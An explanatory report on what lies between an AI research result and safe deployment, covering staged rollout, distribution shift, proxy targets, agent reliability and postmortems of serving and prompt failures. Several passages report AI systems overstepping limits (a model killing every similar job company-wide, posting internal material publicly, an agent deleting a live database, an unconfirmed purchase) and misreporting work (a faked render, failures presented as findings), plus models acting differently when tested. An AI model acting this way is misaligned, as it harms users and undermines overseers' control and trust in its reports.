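# From AI research to safe deployment: what engineering, monitoring and regulation add to technical capability

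## What lies between a research result and a system in daily use?

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, whether with customers, patients or the staff of the company that built it. A good research result is an early step towards deployment. Engineers have to build software around the model, testers look for faults, somebody decides whether to release the system, and a first group of users tries it out. Once it is running, staff monitor it, investigate what goes wrong, and change or withdraw it. Hospitals, driverless-car companies and AI laboratories all go through some version of this sequence, under different names and at very different speeds.

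People worried that systems could work in the laboratory and fail outside it long before today's AI. Software companies had this problem when one team wrote programs and another had to keep them running. By 2008, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the industry was settling on DevOps, a way of working that builds tests and monitoring into development from the start. A version for machine learning, MLOps, came later.

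Medical researchers call the move from a laboratory finding to routine care "translation", and AI tools for hospitals have to make the same move. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and concluded that recommendations about what a trustworthy tool requires are further developed than the evidence on how hospitals monitor and update one. The reviews may draw on some of the same studies, as the team warns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be.

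One idea from safety engineering is that control should begin before a product reaches the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies use internally, cites the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries, where strict rules cover the handling of dangerous products before release.

### Model and system, developer and deployer

A model is the trained network, a huge file of numbers that turns an input, such as a letter, into an output, such as a score. Hardly anyone uses it in that form. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, uses the term "system integration" for the step in which developers combine one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to produce a system that is ready for use. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction in Recital 97, under which models are essential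 components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". For anyone who has to rely on the result, it makes sense to also count the incoming data, the rules for use and the people who act on the output as part of the system, because a fault in any of these can do as much harm as a fault in the network.

A system in daily use can differ greatly from the model underneath it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products from the AI company Anthropic that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations that want to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access. A would-be attacker would find the two products very different, even though testing the model alone would show no difference between them.

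The developer builds the model or the product, and the deployer puts it to use. EU law calls the developer the "provider" and defines the term somewhat more broadly. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal use. In the instructions for the deployer, the provider states the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use it is for and the conditions of that use.

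Each side knows things the other does not. The developer knows what the training data contained and how the tests went, while the deployer knows its own customers or patients and sees what happens to them. Often a third company is involved, because the maker of a product has bought a general-purpose model from another company; the Act calls such a maker a "downstream provider". An AI laboratory whose engineers use its own model is both developer and deployer.

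### The stages in order

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a day from family doctors asking its specialists to see patients. A software company offers a tool that reads the letters and flags the urgent ones so that staff can open those first. In the company's tests, the tool catches 90% of urgent letters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In this invented but ordinary arrangement, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

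| Stage | Who acts | What passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | The company's researchers | A trained model, with its scores on stored letters |
| System building | The company's engineers, with the hospital's computer staff | A working tool with a link to the hospital's post, a screen for staff, a rule for what happens to a flagged letter, and instructions for use |
| Pre-release testing | The company and outside testers, then the hospital on its own letters | Test results and a list of known weaknesses |
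| Release decision | Managers at the company, then clinical leaders at the hospital | Permission to go ahead, usually with conditions, or a refusal that sends the tool back |
| Staged rollout | One clinic first, with the company on call | Early experience, and a decision to widen, hold or stop |
| Monitoring | The hospital for its own patients, the company across all its customers | Measurements, complaints and warnings |
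| Incident response | Hospital staff first, then the company's investigators, and a regulator if the harm is serious | A cause, and a proposed remedy |
| Change or withdrawal | The company alters the tool, or the hospital switches it off | A new version that needs testing, or a return to the old way of sorting letters |

The stages are less orderly in practice than in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of general-purpose AI as overlapping and repeating, sometimes with different developers working on different ones.

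The middle steps of the sequence, testing and deciding, also tend to happen twice. The company tests its tool and decides to sell it, then the hospital has to test it again and decide separately whether to switch it on. El Arab and colleagues call the work done shortly before full activation "deployment-proximal" evaluation. It includes checking the tool against local patients, seeing how it fits into the working day, and running it in shadow mode, where the tool scores live letters but nobody acts on the scores. A hospital that skips this second round is in effect letting the company's decision to sell the tool settle whether to use it.

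Rollout can take months when the product is a large general-purpose model. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but did not release the model generally. It gave access only to partners that maintain important software infrastructure and limited their use to cybersecurity. In June it introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two products built on one model, and had customers with early access run their own tests on Fable 5. Each step gave more people access to a similar kind of capability, with different protections.

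European law precisely defines several terms for the later stages. A "serious incident", in the European Commission's text, is an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" is important for systems like the letter tool, which has no direct contact with patients. If it misses an urgent letter, any harm comes weeks later, because the hospital booked the appointment too late. The same article defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from going on the market, and recall as taking back or disabling a system that deployers already have.

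### The loop, and deployment inside the laboratory

If a tool is changed after it enters use, it has to go back to testing, and experience in use also changes what the tests contain. Suppose the hospital discovers that the tool misses urgent letters that are handwritten and scanned. The company can retrain the model, but it should also add scanned handwriting to its next set of test letters, because the problem did not show up in the old set.

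For the makers of the largest models, this loop begins before any customer is involved. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. It differs from development in that the system is already doing useful work. That work can be on a large scale. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that internal deployment can go on for a long time before the public sees the model.

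Staff often use a model with fewer restrictions than the one customers will get. For research, companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let an internal system read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, none of which an outside chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release because a company that uses its best model to build the next one shapes future products through choices no outsider can examine. Laws in California and New York now address internal use, but Kwon and Casper read them as leaving undefined the key terms that determine when they apply, such as "extensively".

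Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of the loop at work inside a company. Anthropic had let staff use earlier models as soon as the checks made during training looked good enough. This model's gains in capability were large enough to worry the company, so it added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and it had no access to the internal tools that let a model act as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared.

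Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. The company writes that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first let staff use the model, and that the 24-hour review had not caught the most concerning behaviours.

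Anthropic's explanation is mostly practical. The automated tests could not realistically simulate very long working sessions, and the behaviour was rare enough that seeing it took a great many sessions. A small group of testers also uses a model in fewer ways than a whole company does, and with a one-day limit they focused on the most blatant failures. In response, Anthropic adjusted the model's training at several points, added tests for this kind of recklessness, and began investing in evaluations that run inside the real working tools. It reports that the final version is greatly improved, though not free of the problem.

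All of this is a company's account of its own product, though it is more believable than most such accounts because much of it is unflattering. It also describes the loop under favourable conditions, because the people who used the model, those who read the records of what it did and those who could retrain it all worked for one employer. In the hospital, the clerk who notices an odd flag and the engineer who could correct it work for different organisations and may never speak to each other.

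### Capability and readiness

Capability is what a model can do under test conditions. Readiness is a judgement about whether there is good enough evidence that a particular system will do its stated job in a particular place, and that people will notice and correct the failure when it does not. Readiness is therefore a property of the whole system, as Bousetouane (2026) argues in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, and the same tool can be ready for one hospital but not for another.

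Greater capability can make a system less ready for public release because it needs more safeguards. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date and, by essentially all its available measures, its best-aligned one. It withheld the model from general release largely because of its capabilities, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders wanted that skill, but attackers would have wanted it too.

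In November 2026 the company applied the same reasoning to its future products. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. On that view, a finished model can wait some time for release while its safeguards are developed and tested.

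With the letter tool, the gap is more mundane. The 90% and 5% figures measure the tool's capability on letters the company already had. Before relying on it, the hospital needs to know that its own letters resemble the company's, that somebody will open flagged letters the same day, that staff will still read the unflagged ones, and that a named person has the authority to switch off the tool. The company can help with the first by describing its test letters, but the hospital has to arrange the rest.

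## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

Several problems can keep the letter tool from matching its 90% and 5% in a hospital, and fixing one often does nothing to fix another. A hospital with unusual patients has a different problem from one whose tool learned the wrong pattern in training, even if both see the same disappointing results.

### A different mix of cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. In the simplest kind, only the proportions change. Suppose 10% of the letters in the company's test were urgent. Out of 1,000 letters, the tool flags 90 of the 100 urgent ones and 45 (5%) of the other 900. Staff see 135 flags, of which 90 (67%) are right.

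At a hospital where only 2% of letters are urgent, 1,000 letters include 20 urgent ones. The tool flags 18 of these and 49 of the other 980, so 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the base rate (the share of letters that are urgent), s is the share of urgent letters that the tool catches, and f is the share of other letters that it wrongly flags. Only p differs between the two hospitals, so the company's claims about its tool are equally true in both. But at the second hospital nearly three flags in four are false, and it would be understandable if staff stopped hurrying to open the flagged letters. To bring the share of correct flags back to 67%, the tool would have to wrongly flag about 0.9% of the non-urgent letters instead of 5%.

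A hospital can do this sum before it buys a tool, because it needs only a rough count of its own urgent letters. Other kinds of shift are harder to foresee, because the inputs change and the 90% and 5% no longer hold. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in patients, in how staff record data, in local computer systems and in clinicians' habits that can change a tool's performance. Their search found only 18 eligible studies or reports. Direct evidence from live use was limited and weighted towards radiology, so it is hard to say how often each kind of difference causes trouble.

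### Two older hospital cases

The best-known example of changed inputs is a Google system that checked photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On stored photographs, it did about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and the photographs were worse than those in the tests. The designers had set the system to reject any image too poor to grade safely, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

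Refusing to grade a bad photograph is sensible, and a laboratory test would count it as caution. In the clinic, though, a patient might have to travel to a specialist elsewhere because the room was too dim for a good photograph, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed the queue, because each image had to be sent to a remote computer for grading.

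The later evidence is much better. *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed about 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for retina specialists reading the same images, with about the same rate of false alarms. So the model could work in Thai clinics. The problems Beede and colleagues had found came mostly from clinic rooms, internet connections and referral rules, which tests on stored images could not have revealed.

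The second case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a few hours' delay can matter. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, included a sepsis score in its product, and hundreds of hospitals used the score. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

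Wong and colleagues first measured discrimination, which is how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, Epic's score missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already treated promptly.

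Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before relying on it. That may be right, but it means the score as supplied was not ready for every hospital. El Arab and colleagues cite the Michigan result alongside a systematic review that found marked differences in performance between hospitals. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) link poorly validated sepsis tools to alert fatigue, in which false alerts make clinicians less responsive when a patient really is getting worse.

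Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Two other studies examined the earlier version. In a randomised trial in one American emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received the alerts, so a mediocre score can evidently still help a team that organises itself around them. However, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that the score's predictions were little better than chance before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a common first step when they suspect sepsis. Some of the score's apparent skill therefore reflected what they already suspected.

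### Learning the wrong thing

A model that picks up on the doctors' suspicions has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts a clearer example, in which a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, and the ink was visible in the photographs. In use, the photograph is supposed to help the doctor decide, so there would be no ink yet.

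Shortcuts are hard to catch because relying on the ink improves test scores. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the image does not show, such as how fast the lesion had grown. A model that ignored the ink would therefore score lower than one that used it, and a developer who picks the model with the best score will pick the wrong one.

Underspecification is a different failure, in which good and bad models score equally well on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

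Suppose that every urgent letter in the letter tool's training data describes an alarming symptom and carries a note that the family doctor has telephoned, and that no other letter has either. The tool's score is a × symptom + b × note, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Any a and b that add up to 1 give a perfect result on these letters. With a = 1 and b = 0, the tool uses only the symptom; with a = 0 and b = 1, it uses only the note. Testing on more letters from the same source can't distinguish the two versions. At a hospital where family doctors never telephone, the first version works perfectly and the second misses every urgent case. Something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training can decide which version the company gets.

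D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and checking that the ordinary test scores stayed about the same. Then they ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe a specific behaviour. Some compared subgroups of patients, some used data from a different source, and some altered a single input to see whether the answer changed when it should not. They found the problem in all four areas they tested: image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

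Models that were trained in the same way and scored about the same on the standard test behaved differently from one another in the stress tests. If a mismatch between training data and use were the only problem, the models should all have got worse together and shown the same defects. This variation also means that a company that retrains its tool on the same data with the same method, and gets the same score, may still have made a different product.

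The models in that study are small and old by today's standards, and the result does not show how large the effect is in a current general-purpose model. But the reasoning applies to models of any size, because developers who choose a model by its test score leave to chance any differences that the score does not capture.

### A target that stands in badly for the goal

Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train and test on something they can measure. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used American algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked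 Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected for extra help. Correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

Conteh and colleagues list this as a documented harm of hospital AI rather than a potential one. Inaccurate prediction did not cause the harm. An algorithm can forecast costs accurately, pass every test of its forecasts and still send help to the wrong people. More test data of the same kind would only confirm that it forecasts costs well.

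The same problem now affects the grading of AI models that do office and design work. Human experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to use another AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake picture that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied as a render of a 3D model. To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and an AI judge that cannot reliably operate the software will not do that. The stand-in target here is work that looks right to the judge. The Center also cites OpenAI's finding that its automated grader for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, agreed with human experts about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That gap is small on average, but the errors matter more if they cluster in cases of faked work.

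### Errors that add up over a long task

A tool that sorts letters makes one decision per letter, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and errors are independent, it finishes n steps without a mistake with probability rⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would therefore complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete nine in ten such tasks, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable per step.

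This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent catches and repairs some of its own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without an unrepaired error. But some errors are harder to repair than others. An agent can rerun a failed search, but it may have no way to restore a deleted file. Errors are also not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably keep misunderstanding them.

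An average success rate hides most of this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture to divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It defines twelve measures across these parts, designed so that an agent's raw success rate does not determine the result.

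To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 1. An agent with an even chance on every task also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is 0. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check the second agent's work every time.

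Robustness covers how an agent copes when an outside tool fails, a database returns its columns in a different order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability covers whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, so that people know when to check its work. For safety, the group multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, and subtracts the result from 1. They leave this figure out of the overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare but severe failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still get 0.99 for safety.

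The group tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose over that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The leading companies' models had similar reliability, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one company. The group says consistency and predictability most need research. The study used only two benchmarks, and its models are older than the ones on sale at the end of 2026. The overall reliability score also weights its parts equally, so how far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends partly on that choice. Still, the failures the group lists from real use are consistent with such a lag. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation, as it was supposed to.

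*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that because most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, evaluators should examine the whole course of a task and not just the result. An agent can do something that nobody would have allowed and still reach the right answer.

### Leading models on real work

In the October 2026 round of its tests, the research group Epoch AI gave six current models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged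 65%.

They regard 65% as a failed task. If a member of staff had handed in any of this work, somebody would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their responses too tightly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading the report without access to the set-up might well have believed it.

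In November, Epoch published results for six newer models. None of them met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer relying on the index would have expected no difference. In the research tasks, the models commonly reused existing ideas, settled for a first attempt and failed to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they would be poor at checking their own work.

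This is a small test by one organisation, which wrote the tasks and marked the answers, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the choice of judge. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, which lowered the average. But a separate benchmark, AA-Briefcase, gave an even worse result earlier in the year. Its projects would take weeks and require finding the necessary information among thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks.

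The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between 3% and scores like 65% or 82%. If a piece of work must meet 20 criteria before an employer can use it, and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, the model will produce usable work about 12% of the time.

### Will better models close the gap?

The past two years of progress might suggest that these failures are temporary, and Epoch's results lend that view some support. Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October and its successor scored 82% in November, so if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in a month. A model is now good enough at the chart-making task that Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work.

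Compounding errors should shrink the most as models improve. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 90%. But at the lower rate, the chance for a 1,000-step task is 37%, and people will presumably start assigning tasks of that length once shorter ones go well. Users may then see about as many failures as before, though on harder work, and those failures may be harder to spot. The Decoder reports that the kinds of error on AA-Briefcase change as models get better, with the weaker models failing at basic execution.

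Greater capability partly reduces distribution shift. A very broadly trained model will have learned from scanned handwriting, odd abbreviations and letters in several languages, so fewer of a hospital's letters will be unlike its training data. Greater accuracy also helps with rare cases. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.9% of non-urgent letters would be as trustworthy at the second hospital as the original was at the first. However capable the model is, the company still needs the hospital to count its urgent letters to learn the base rate, and a clinic still has to darken its examination room.

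When a model can use shortcuts, making it more capable can make it worse. If the ink around a skin lesion improves the test score, a model that extracts more from its training data will rely more on the ink. Fixing this requires different data, such as photographs taken before any doctor has marked the skin. Higher scores do not fix underspecification either, because the problem is in what the test doesn't measure. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can push a model towards the right behaviour without losing test performance, provided that they first write down what that behaviour is and test for it.

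Greater capability helps least when the target is badly chosen. A model that forecast medical costs better would have ranked patients by cost more accurately and still left out the same people. When an AI judges the work, greater capability could help or hurt. A judge that can operate 3D software would catch the fake render, but a more skilled worker could produce a fake that passes inspection. Better models would not obviously reduce two other problems. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, and people sometimes get worse results with a model's help than the model gets alone.

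## What has to be built around a model?

The idea that the model is a small part of a working system goes back to Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Drawing on their experience at Google, they gave a rough estimate that machine learning might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, while the rest moves data into and out of the model.

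Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992 to describe the later cost of building software quickly. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning systems build up more of this debt than ordinary programs, because their behaviour depends on data as well as code and engineers have few tools for checking the data. They call this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the letter tool relies partly on an old patient-numbering scheme. If a programmer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers a year later, the tool will get worse even though nobody has changed the model. Correcting the hospital's scanner would also introduce errors if it had always misread a certain abbreviation and the model had learned to allow for that.

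### Data pipelines

The data pipeline is the software that collects the model's inputs and puts them into the form it expects. For the letter tool, the pipeline scans paper letters, extracts the text and matches each letter to a patient. If it drops every second page, the model will score the remaining pages with no sign that any are missing. Checking that inputs have the expected number, length and format before they reach the model guards against this.

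Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a worldwide outage because it lacked such a check (Cloudflare, 2025). It uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each visit comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists which features of a visit to consider, and Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made the query behind the file return duplicates. The list grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, and the software that reads the file crashed because this exceeded its limit.

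Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages for about three hours, until engineers put back an earlier copy of the file. The engineers were slow to find the cause partly because only some of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led them to suspect an attack. By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its procedures so that the software rejects a file it cannot read and keeps using the last good one.

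### Serving the model: three faults in 2025

Serving a model, or running it for users, takes hardware, software that distributes requests among the machines, and code that turns the model's calculations into text. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in its serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

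One fault, which began on 5 August, routed some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share was lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September and had finished on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September.

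A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to a wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than average.

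The next fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers running on Google's chips. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or fragments of words) that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic does not say what share of users was affected. It now tests for unexpected characters before deploying a change.

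The hardest fault to find was an old one in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper problem in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. Once it was gone, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, even for a prompt that had worked on the previous request.

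Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar symptoms, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It again doesn't say what share of users was affected. Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. A forgotten workaround that supports a part of the system nobody fully understands is a good example of technical debt.

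Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on a small group first, but these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated slip, so the scores did not reflect the damage users were reporting. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

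Some engineers thought this was not enough. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism seems fair in the case of the compiler fault, since a test could have compared the shortcut with the exact calculation. But the shortcut failed only with certain models and certain numbers of requests in a batch, so a simple unit test might have missed the fault too.

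### Instructions and default settings: three changes in 2026

A deployed model also works under settings and standing instructions that most users never see. One of these is the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Engineers can change it in minutes, so a change can seem minor. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes how three changes to the software around the model made Claude Code worse in March and April. The trained models were not the cause, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) noticed no decline. The company does not state what share of users any of the changes affected.

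On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from testing that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users could switch back to high, and the company added notices to make this clearer, but most stayed with the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

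The next change, on 26 March, was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume an idle session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it took each step. After an hour's inactivity, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

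This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Afterwards, they ran their automated reviewer on the faulty code. It found the bug when using the newer Claude Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code available, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This single retrospective test is weak evidence that better models can help engineers maintain the software around them.

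The last change was an addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company also told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

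Anthropic now says it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It will also allow a waiting period for changes that might make the model less capable, and release them gradually.

Outside evidence broadly supports this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code was reasoning less and more often editing straight away instead of researching the problem first. These symptoms fit the three causes, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. Some users remained suspicious. One reported that the length instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had been removed, and another suspected that the real reason for trimming idle sessions was to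 save money.

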